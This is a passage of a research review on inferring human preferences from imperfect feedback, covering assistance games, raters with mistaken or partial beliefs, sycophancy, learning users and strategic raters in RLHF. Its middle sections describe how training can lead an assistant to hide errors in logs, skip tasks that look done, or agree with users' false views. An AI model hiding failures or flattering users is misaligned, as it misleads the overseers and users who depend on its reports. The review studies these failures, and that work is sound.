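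These results show that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people without a theory of how they teach. The human model includes whatever teaching the five people did, but it may not predict how people would adapt to an assistant that behaves very differently from a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game. They propose using the method for language models, with chat messages as actions and another language model simulating the person, but they haven't built such a system.

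Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot can settle the goal in a single step, so the whole game can be solved exactly. The performance of ordinary inference is limited in these games because some actions look equally good for several goals. They demonstrate their approach on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games and gives efficient algorithms by which the person and the assistant can each learn a near-optimal policy without a central planner. This addresses part of the coordination problem if people learn roughly as the algorithms prescribe.

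*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) replaces the person's reward function with a proxy, *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the person's actions influence what happens next. The paper applies this to coding assistants. The assistant doesn't need to infer exactly what the person wants, but it may expand options the person doesn't care about.

### People who don't know their own objective

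In every assistance game described here, the person sees θ at the start. One objection is that people often don't know what they want, and certainly don't carry a reward function in their heads.

A person can know their objective θ without being able to state it. Malik and colleagues prevent their simulated person from naming the recipe, to represent the difficulty people have in saying what they want. The person's choices only have to depend on θ, as a cook's use of salt depends on a taste the cook couldn't write down. The objective can also be narrow. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

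This reply works better for literal people than for pedagogic ones. To see that walking on the pavement might mislead the robot, a person has to know that grass is fine and imagine what someone with a different objective would do. People who can recognise a good result only when they see it may be unable to choose informative signals in advance. A designer could extend the game so that the person is also uncertain about θ, but the robot would then need a model of how the person learns θ. The Minecraft study doesn't test this case, because the researchers told participants which house to build.

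## People who judge on mistaken or incomplete beliefs

In an assistance game, the person and the robot both see the state of the world at every step. Real people often see less, or misunderstand what they see. Suppose a driver gives a garage five stars because the warning light on her dashboard has gone out. If the mechanic only disconnected the light, her rating is still good evidence of what she wants, but she gave it for a repair that never happened.

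To interpret a signal based on mistaken or incomplete beliefs, an agent needs a *belief model*, an account of what the person giving the signal thinks has happened or will happen. Formally, false beliefs are part of the planner, as cognitive biases are. But it is useful to treat false beliefs separately because an agent often has independent evidence about them, such as a record of what the person could see.

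### Mistaken pictures of how the world works

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) deals with people who misjudge what their own actions will do. A driver who brakes too late on ice may want to stop as much as anyone else but expect the tyres to grip. Her actions are poor, but they would be close to the best available if the world worked as she imagines.

The rules by which actions lead to new states are called the *dynamics*. Reddy and colleagues start from the maximum causal entropy model of the person and replace the real dynamics with T, the person's own picture of them:

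Q(s, a) = average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), with s′ drawn from T

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions.

A recording shows which button someone pressed and where they ended up, but not where they expected to end up. If R is also unknown, many combinations of R and T explain the same presses. Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with training tasks whose rewards they know. Their algorithm fits a separate Q-function for each task and a single T for all of them, favoring values that make the person's actions probable and penalizing differences between the two sides of the first equation. It then holds T fixed to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

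One training task isn't enough to work out what a person believes each button does, even when the rewards are known. Suppose someone wants to reach a door to the north and presses the button marked "left". They may believe that "left" goes north, or that every button leads to the door. Tasks with different goals rule out the second explanation, because the same button can't lead straight to every goal. The researchers also tried assuming that people expect each button to do something that one of the buttons really does.

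Reddy and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on simulated users who had mixed up the buttons for moving around a 7-by-7 grid. An IRL algorithm that assumed the users knew the buttons failed to learn what they wanted, but it learned accurate rewards once it was given the users' beliefs about what the buttons did. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

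They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The game had nine landing sites, and each person made five unaided attempts at each. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The algorithm searched for a version of the game's physics in which their actions made more sense, and selected one that ran more slowly than the real game.

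The researchers used this picture to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player expected to go and took the action that would actually get closest to that. It didn't need to know where the player wanted to land. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

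The study is good evidence that the learned belief model was useful, but weaker evidence that players held those beliefs. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier for anyone to land. The study had no group that played a slowed-down game without the belief model. Slow reactions could also make someone who understands the physics play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because planning is hard. Whether players held the beliefs wouldn't matter much for steering the craft, but explaining gravity wouldn't help a player who was only slow.

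The method also assumes that the person's beliefs about the game don't change, so it doesn't suit someone who is still learning it. Only the simulations tested whether the method improves the inference of unknown rewards.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The Lunar Lander players could watch everything the spacecraft did, but people who rate AI systems often see only part of what the system does. For example, an assistant that searches the web or runs commands on a computer does much of its work out of the user's sight, so the user judges it by a log or a final answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF learns from raters with such a partial view.

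In their model, s is the full sequence of states in an episode, o is what the rater observes, and G(s) is the episode's return, meaning its total reward by the rater's own standards. B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to each sequence after seeing o. The rater judges the episode by its expected return under this belief:

perceived return of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The rater chooses between two episodes with Boltzmann probabilities based on the return they perceive in each. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the perceived return as the true return. With unlimited comparisons, it selects the policy that looks best to the rater.

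Suppose an assistant installs software. Success is worth 10 to the user and failure 0. The assistant can let errors appear in the log or suppress them, and the user sees only the log. A clean log makes the user 90% sure that the installation worked.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No errors | 10 | 9 |
| Failure, reported | An error | 0 | 0 |
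| Failure, hidden | No errors | 0 | 9 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors, since a hidden failure earns 9 points more than a reported one. This can happen even with a careful user, whose 90% estimate may have been accurate when training began. If half of all installations fail and the assistant learns to suppress every error, only half of the installations with clean logs will have succeeded, but the user will keep giving clean logs a 9 until they notice.

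Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy disappears if the rater knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. In the example, such a rater would give every clean log a 5, which is also the average true value. They consider this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater overestimates an episode if its perceived return is higher than its true return, and underestimates it if the perceived return is lower. Lang and colleagues average the size of each error over the episodes a policy produces, and compare the policy that RLHF selects with the truly best one. They define two failures:

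- **Deceptive inflation:** the selected policy makes the rater overestimate more than the best policy does, and it looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** the selected policy makes the rater underestimate less than the best policy does, but it is truly worse.

Hiding errors in the log is deceptive inflation, which by definition doesn't require intent. The researchers' example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The advisor ends up better informed, but the time is badly used.

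They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, a policy that RLHF wrongly prefers to the best one must show at least one of these failures. The argument follows from the definitions:

1. The amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation.
2. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so this amount must be larger for the selected policy.
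3. It can only be larger if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. Higher overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

Another of their examples can produce either failure, depending on how trusting the rater is. An assistant has installed the programming language Python, which is worth 1 point, and can try to add the software library NumPy. The attempt earns another 5 points if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. With the default settings, the log mentions NumPy only if there is an error, so a log that doesn't mention it may mean that the attempt succeeded or that the assistant never tried. With "verbose" settings, the log also reports success, but it is longer than users like. Suppose the long log loses 1 point and half of all attempts succeed.

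| What the assistant does | True value | Average rating if silence suggests a 10% chance of success | Average rating if silence suggests a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with default log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Tries, with verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

As the rater becomes more trusting, training switches from producing an assistant that writes long logs (overjustification) to one that skips the job (deceptive inflation). The switch happens when the rater takes silence to mean a 30% chance of success. No amount of trust leads to the best policy, because a silent success looks the same to the rater as not trying, and trying also risks a visible failure. Lang and colleagues trained agents in this environment with a range of trust levels and penalties, and the agents' choices matched the predicted thresholds with four exceptions.

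### What stays unknown when the belief model is known

A designer who knew that a clean log makes the user 90% sure of success could take this into account. Let x be the value of a success and y the value of a hidden failure. The rating of 9 then means that

0.9x + 0.1y = 9

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, x = 10 and y = 0, satisfy it, but so do other pairs, such as x = 9 and y = 9, or x = 0 and y = 90. An agent that settled on the last pair would break installations on purpose and hide the errors. Further ratings of clean logs would only repeat the same equation.

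Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the set of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. Adding 1 to x and subtracting 9 from y is one such change. Unlike shaping terms, these changes can affect which policy is best.

The designer could resolve the ambiguity in the example by assuming that a failure is worth the same whether or not the assistant reports it. Then y = 0, so x must be 10. This is an assumption about what the user wants, and many users would mind a hidden failure more than a reported one.

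Another solution is to find an observation that leaves the user with a different degree of confidence. Suppose a shorter log makes them 50% sure of success and gets a 5. Then

0.5x + 0.5y = 5

and the two equations together give x = 10 and y = 0. The user never had to find out what really happened. Their uncertainty only had to vary, in a way the agent knew about.

The agent's belief model will never be exact. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The same error in the model matters more when the user's beliefs vary less from log to log. If the short log makes the user 49% sure and they rate it 4.9, an agent that assumes 50% infers a value of about −0.2 for a hidden failure instead of 0. If the two logs make the user 90% and 87% sure, and the agent assumes 90% and 88%, it infers −4.5 instead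 of 0.

In a small experiment with simulated raters, the researchers compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the raters' beliefs. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, and the informed version found it in three. Ambiguity remained in one of those three, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also give an example in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF. Knowing the rater's beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement unless something else resolves the ambiguity.

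### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is simple or secure. Each feature has a true strength in an episode, a strength that the rater believes it has, and a reward that represents how much the rater likes it:

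true value = sum over features of (true strength × reward)

rating = sum over features of (believed strength × reward)

Here, a belief model specifies the features, their true and believed strengths, and any restrictions on what the rewards could be. The agent infers the rewards from the ratings and the believed strengths, then applies those rewards to the true strengths.

In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. An agent that takes this feedback at face value learns to put the hand in front of the ball, but if it knows what the evaluators believed, it can conclude that they like grasping and learn to do that instead.

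In another example, the agent wants to write stories for a child called Alice, who has rated four.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The ratings of stories 2 and 4 together imply that a non-linear plot is worth 2 and moral lessons −1. The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. If these are the only features Alice cares about, the agent can use the four ratings to predict how much she would like any new story.

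Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. This happens when every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has believed to be present. Prior knowledge about the rewards can also make a model complete. If we already knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, we wouldn't need Alice's rating of the third story.

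Completeness fails if the rater never notices a feature. Suppose a rater looks at four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. She believes none of the four has a hole, so her ratings contain no information about how she values security, and even a reward function that gives points for security holes fits her ratings perfectly.

If we add a fifth piece of code with a hole that she does notice, her rating of it shows how much she dislikes holes. This removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first hole. People therefore don't have to catch every problem, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind.

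The agent does have to know which problems the evaluator missed. Suppose valid code is worth 5 points and a security hole subtracts 8. The evaluator rates two pieces of valid code, each with a hole. She misses the hole in the first and gives it a 5, but notices the hole in the second and gives it a −3. If the agent knows the value of valid code but thinks she noticed both holes, the first rating implies that a hole subtracts nothing and the second that it subtracts 8. The best compromise is a penalty of 4, half the true figure.

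### When the belief model is itself uncertain

Designers don't know every feature that people care about, let alone what people believe about those features. Lang and Forré therefore look for a belief model that can be used in place of the real one. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. The covering model can contain thousands of features that the rater has never thought about.

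A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the real one, and often more. But if it leaves none, the agent can infer the right values from the ratings without identifying the rater's features.

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large neural network, such as a language model. They cite evidence that these networks represent many human concepts linearly, which means that a weighted sum of the network's internal activations tells us how strongly a concept is present. If this holds for everything the rater cares about, weighted sums of activations can also represent the rater's values. The proposed method has four steps:

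1. Give the network what the rater saw, in a way that makes its activations reflect the rater's understanding.
2. Find the weights on those activations that best predict the ratings.
3. Give the network the full record of what the AI system did, and apply the same weights to get a score.
4. Train the AI system to score well.

The first step is the most speculative. If the rater only lacks information, it may be enough to hide the same information from the reward model while it learns from the ratings. The method is then almost the same as ordinary RLHF. In the software example, the reward model would learn from logs alone that failures are bad. When it is later given the full record of a hidden failure, it might identify the failure and give it a low score.

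An unskilled rater is harder to imitate. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They point out that a network's activations can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when its output is false. A network prompted to think like the evaluator might therefore still detect the security hole she missed. The second step would then treat her good rating as approval of code with a hole in it.

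Nobody has shown that this method works in practice, and Lang and Forré describe it as preliminary. Their theory also requires the substitute to cover the real belief model exactly, and they leave approximate covering to future work.

### Approval of language models' answers

People who rate a chatbot's answer can usually read all of it, but when they don't know whether it is true, they have to rely on their own opinion. Suppose a rater considers a correct answer worth 10 and a wrong one worth 0, and is 80% sure of a view that happens to be false. An answer that agrees with this view seems worth 8, and one that corrects it seems worth 2. Someone who knew the truth but enjoyed agreement could give the same ratings. The first rater would want the correction and the second wouldn't, but a reward model fitted to the ratings would be the same for both.

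*Sycophancy* is the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, they found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their judgements sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. Optimising responses against these reward models sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences probably explain part of the sycophancy they observed.

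Wen and colleagues (2024) studied raters who had too little time or expertise to check the answers or code they were rating. RLHF increased the raters' approval without making the work more correct. Lang and colleagues cite this as evidence for deceptive inflation. It is more direct evidence than their own simulations because real people overestimated the work.

More recent work suggests that preference data encourage sycophancy less uniformly than the early studies might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three data sets, Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, using a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between data sets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The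 paper also cites another recent study that found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses across four data sets.

If users are often right, a preference for responses that match their views is partly a preference for correct answers, which affects how we interpret the earlier result. A small average difference could still have a large effect, because training reinforces whatever raises the score and may make models agree more on the particular topics where raters reward agreement. The re-examination measures people's preferences, so it doesn't show how sycophantic current models are after training.

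People's favorable opinions of sycophantic models make the problem harder to notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, considered them less biased, and were more willing to use them again.

A rater who thinks a model is unbiased may treat its agreement as independent evidence. Suppose a rater is 80% sure of a view and thinks the model is right 90% of the time. If the model agrees, the rater's confidence rises to 97% by Bayes' rule. But if the model would have agreed with any view, its answer contains no information about which view is right, and the rater should have stayed at 80%. If a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, the rater now values the agreeing answer at 9.7 instead of 8. The next round of training therefore rewards agreement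 even more strongly, although the rater still wants the truth and only their beliefs have changed.

### Helping the evaluator

Designers can also try to improve the signal by helping people judge more accurately. In the software example, suppose the user gets a tool that detects half of all hidden failures and never raises a false alarm. The user gives a 0 to any failure the tool detects. If a clean log passes the check, the user is about 95% sure of success and rates it about 9.5. Hiding a failure now gets an average rating of about 4.7, down from 9 but still more than the 0 for reporting it.

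The incentive to hide failures disappears only if the tool catches all of them or if people penalise concealment more than failure. If a hidden failure is worth −10 to the user, hiding scores about −0.5 on average, and the assistant does better to report. Lang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their version of the example, where a failed installation loses 5 points and hiding it loses a further r. Hiding is the better choice for the assistant if the user's suspicion on seeing a clean log is below 5/(5 + r). When r is 5, the user has to be at least 50% suspicious to deter it.

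Suspicion can also cause harm. When an installation is so likely to fail that the assistant shouldn't attempt it, a suspicious user may interpret the assistant's silence as a hidden error. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF can then produce another case of overjustification, training the assistant to attempt the installation anyway because a visible failure looks better to the user than silence.

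The detection tool has a second benefit for an agent with a belief model. When the user rates a failure that the tool exposed, the agent learns the value of y directly and can use it to interpret the ratings of clean logs. The tool then doesn't have to catch every failure, for the same reason that the evaluator didn't have to notice every security hole. But the agent has to update its belief model when the user starts using the tool, because a clean log now makes the user 95% sure instead of 90%.

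Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations, in which people see everything, with many cheap ones, in which they don't. They also suggest letting people ask the AI system about anything that matters to their judgement. This would help only if the system's answers revealed the information it had, and the researchers note that getting a system to do this reliably is an unsolved problem.

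Evaluators who lack expertise need a different kind of help. Lang and Forré review several encouraging results. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Experiments on reading comprehension supported debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Two studies from 2024 found that making the debaters more persuasive helped judges identify the truth. However, it is unclear why people should trust the critic, especially if it also learned from human approval.

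Showing people more of a system's work won't help if they are wrong about the subject itself. The rater with the false view needs evidence against it. If a critique reduced their confidence in that view from 80% to 30%, they would value the correct answer at 7 and the sycophantic one at 3, and would rate the correct one higher. But they would have to trust the critique more than their own opinion, and people who consider sycophantic models less biased may prefer a critic that agrees with them.

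## People who are still learning, exaggerate, or are influenced by the agent

Most of the methods described so far assume that the person follows one policy for as long as the agent watches. But people's policies change as they find out what they like. People also adjust their signals to get a better result from the agent, and sometimes the agent's actions change what they say or want.

### Watching someone learn

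Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the film user who tries several genres before settling on thrillers as their motivating example. In their model, a person repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. The agent sees only the actions and must repeatedly estimate the reward function. What the agent can infer depends on how the person learns.

A *no-regret learner* can explore in any way, provided that their average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For example, a user whose total regret after T films is √T has an average regret of 0.1 per film over the first 100 films and 0.01 over the first 10,000. A *Boltzmann learner* applies the Boltzmann formula to their current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. Since β stays fixed, this learner still sometimes picks worse options even after learning the true rewards.

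Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the agent's error in three ways. In the table, "guaranteed" means that some method makes the average error per step shrink to zero.

| What the agent tries to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probability of each choice under the Boltzmann formula | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of every reward | Impossible | Guaranteed |

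To find a no-regret learner's best action, the agent can assign a reward of 1 to the person's last action and 0 to all others. Acting on this estimate means copying the person one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's total regret exceeds the person's by at most 1. The method works however the person learns, but the agent never finds the best action before they do.

The agent can't learn the sizes of the rewards from a successful learner, because such a learner stops trying the alternatives. Suppose a user watches a thriller every evening. This user has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and westerns 0, or both are worth ½. The two reward functions differ by ½ for each genre, so whatever the agent estimates, it is off by at least ¼ under one of them. Observing the user for more evenings doesn't reduce this error. The agent can still recommend thrillers, but it can't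 tell how much the user would lose if only westerns were available.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because they still choose westerns occasionally. The agent can estimate how much more the user values thrillers by applying the inverse of the Boltzmann formula to the frequency of each choice so far. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than westerns and β = 1, so that an informed user picks thrillers 73% of the time. For the first 20 films the user doesn't know which genre is better and picks each equally often, then learns the truth at once. If the choices match these proportions, the agent estimates the gap at 0.47 after 40 films, 0.89 after 200 and 0.99 after 2,000. It doesn't need to know when the user stopped exploring, because the early choices become a small part of the record.

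The open conjectures are about how fast the errors shrink. If every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, the agent's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best action, so the guarantee in the bottom row already limits the error in the top one. But unlike the conjectured bounds, that guarantee is weak if the person rarely picks some action, and it applies only once they have tried every action.

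These results are all theoretical, and the guarantee for reward sizes requires the agent to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a Boltzmann learner must eventually estimate every reward perfectly, which people with limited time and attention may never do.

### Helping someone learn

An agent that can act may learn more than one that only watches, because it can give the person experiences they wouldn't have chosen. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot helping someone organise a desk. The robot could suggest an arrangement that the person had never thought to try and that improves their posture.

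The formal version uses a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. In each round, the person asks the robot to pull an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and the payout, but the robot never sees the payout.

If the person already knows the payouts and asks for the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm requested most often. Its expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Someone learning from payouts alone can't achieve this, because their regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time.

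The same rule can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.5. Another gives a reward of 1 with 80% probability, but that probability is unknown. The person tries the unknown arm once and gets nothing, which happens one time in five. They then ask for the safe arm every round. A robot that follows the most frequent request, or the latest if there is a tie, pulls the safe arm too. Neither ever tries the better arm again, so the person gets an average of 0.3 less per round than that arm would give.

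Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap if the person most often asks for the arm with the best average so far. The robot pulls every arm occasionally, but less often as time goes on, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most. The person then sees enough results from each arm that their favourite becomes the one that is actually best.

They also found that people who learn well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and someone asks for the same arm again after a win and a random other arm after a loss. This person keeps leaving good arms after bad luck, so their regret grows in proportion to time. But the robot can work out the last pull's reward from each request, so it can play as well as if it had seen every reward itself.

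In general, the requests must carry enough information to identify the best arm. With four arms, Chan and colleagues' bound requires at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits for the robot to be wrong at most 10% of the time.

Robots were trained to help five kinds of simulated learner in a four-armed bandit task lasting 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the learner's total payout.

| How the person learns | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know the payouts |
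|---|---|---|
| Asks for the best arm so far, with occasional random requests | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each arm as often as they think it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating a learner as an expert gave worse results than offering no help in four of the five cases. The exception, in the fourth row, is a rule that other researchers have used to model human behaviour in this kind of game, so the mistake may do less harm with real people than the other rows suggest. Even with the right model, help slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, because the training method was only approximate.

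A robot with the wrong model of how a person learns can also do harm. The learner in the first row benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model. But a robot trained for that learner also helped the learners in the next three rows. Chan and colleagues didn't test people, and their learners' tastes never changed.

### Two people and one light

People who know what they want may still misreport it if doing so gets them a better result. Suppose two colleagues share an office light that can be set from 0 to 100. Ana wants 60 and Ben wants 40, and an agent sets the light to the average of their reports.

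| What they report | Setting |
|---|---|
| Both truthful: 60 and 40 | 50 |
| Ana strategic, Ben truthful: 80 and 40 | 60 |
| Both strategic: 100 and 0 | 50 |

Once both report strategically, neither can gain by changing their report. The light is back at 50, but the agent no longer knows how much light either of them wants. Colleagues who wanted 51 and 49, or 95 and 5, would send these same two numbers. This matters if the agent uses the reports for anything else, such as deciding whether to give the colleagues separate offices.

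The outcome can get worse too. If Ana wants 90 and Ben wants 70, the average of what they want is 80. Ana reports 100, and Ben reports 40 to bring the setting down to 70. An agent that takes his report literally will conclude that he likes a dim room.

A person who has the agent to themselves has little reason to exaggerate. If Ana had her own light, reporting 80 would get her 80, which is 20 too bright. Her interest and the agent's aim are the same, so she does best by telling the truth, as long as the agent understands it and can act on it.

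Ana again has a reason to exaggerate if the agent has limits of its own. Suppose her light moves only halfway from its usual setting of 50 to the one she requests. She then has to ask for 70 to get 60. An agent that understood this could infer 60 from her request for 70. But if she wanted 75 or more, she would ask for 100, the maximum, so the agent couldn't tell which of those settings she wanted. The designer can remove this kind of exaggeration by improving the agent, but that doesn't remove the conflict between Ana and Ben.

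A different rule for combining reports can help. The agent could add a fixed vote of 50 and use the median, the middle of the three numbers. Ana's 60 and Ben's 40 then give 50. If Ana reports 100, the setting is still 50, and if she reports less than 50, she can only move it away from what she wants. Reporting honestly is therefore at least as good for her as any other report, whatever Ben does. A rule with this property is called *strategyproof*.

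*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same reasoning to people who rate AI systems. Evaluators can pull down an average by giving a lower rating than they mean, but they have no reason to if the median is used instead. The paper also considers building separate systems for groups that disagree. People within a group that agrees then have no motive to exaggerate, but this approach doesn't work where one system has to serve everyone.

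### Raters who want to steer a model

RLHF usually combines many people's judgements, so its raters are in the same position as Ana and Ben. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who compare pairs of answers and want the trained model to suit their own tastes. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. A strategic rater chooses as if their weights were different. The developer wants to maximise *welfare*, the average of the raters' true rewards.

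Suppose one rater values only clarity and another only detail. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on clarity and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, their combined reward is 1 for A and ¾ for B, so training favours A. But if the first rater chooses as if they disliked detail as much as they value clarity, the two raters' weights on detail cancel out. The combined reward is then ½ for A and ¾ for B, so training favours B. Compared with honest rating, the first rater gains ¼ and the second loses ½.

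A rater can do much more damage by exaggerating the value of something nobody cares about. Suppose nine raters value answer A at 1 and B at 0, and a tenth values B at 1 and A at 0. B uses bullet points, which none of the ten care about. If the tenth rater pretends that bullet points are worth 10, B beats A by 11 to 9 in total reported reward, and the raters' combined true reward falls from 9 to 1. In practice, a rater can easily overstate a preference by choosing the same way every time, because perfectly consistent choices count as evidence of a large difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

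They also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, under which no rater can gain by lying. Without further assumptions, any such method with k raters can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof translates the problem into voting. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does very badly if everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does very badly if nobody likes either option.

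Their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by assuming that the model can vary each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that the comparisons leave plausible for each rater.
3. For each feature, find the median weight across raters, allowing for every combination within those ranges.
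4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case reward under the medians that remain possible.

With plenty of data, this amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. The tenth rater can exaggerate how much they like bullet points, but still has only one vote on them. In the example with clarity and detail, the assumption fails because the only clearer answer has less detail.

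The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift a median in ways a rater could exploit. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so collecting four times as many comparisons halves the possible gain. The bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a lie could push the model towards almost any behaviour.

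The loss of welfare is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median in place of the average, and the second from errors in estimating the weights. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater makes 16 times as many comparisons.

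The first term shrinks with more raters only if the median of their weights approaches the average. Using the median removes the reward for exaggeration, but it also ignores how strongly people feel. If six raters slightly enjoy sarcasm and four hate it, the model will be sarcastic. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

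### Listeners who train their own recommendations

These results describe what raters could gain by lying but don't measure how often they do. The closest experiment with real people is in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), where 750 participants used a music player the researchers had built. Half were told to expect personalised music recommendations at the end. The rest were told only that the study would use their behaviour to understand people's tastes.

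After a warm-up session, participants received one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. The algorithm's recommendations didn't depend on which description participants received. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, which makes it unlikely that everyone was just trying to please the researchers.

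This is good evidence that people's signals depend on how they think the agent works, but it doesn't show that the signals were false. A listener who clicks "like" more often may only be using the channel that the algorithm uses, as a pedagogic person would. Explaining an algorithm to its users can therefore change the data even when the designer isn't trying to change how people answer, whereas the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* were designed to do that.

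In the survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on the platforms they normally use, in ways that would mislead an agent that takes behaviour literally. Some ignored songs they liked because they expected the service to recommend too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. These recommenders are designed to suit each user, so the participants were probably responding to the agent's limits rather than to a conflict with other people. Paid raters may behave differently, since they often won't use the model they help to train.

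### When the agent can choose what it learns

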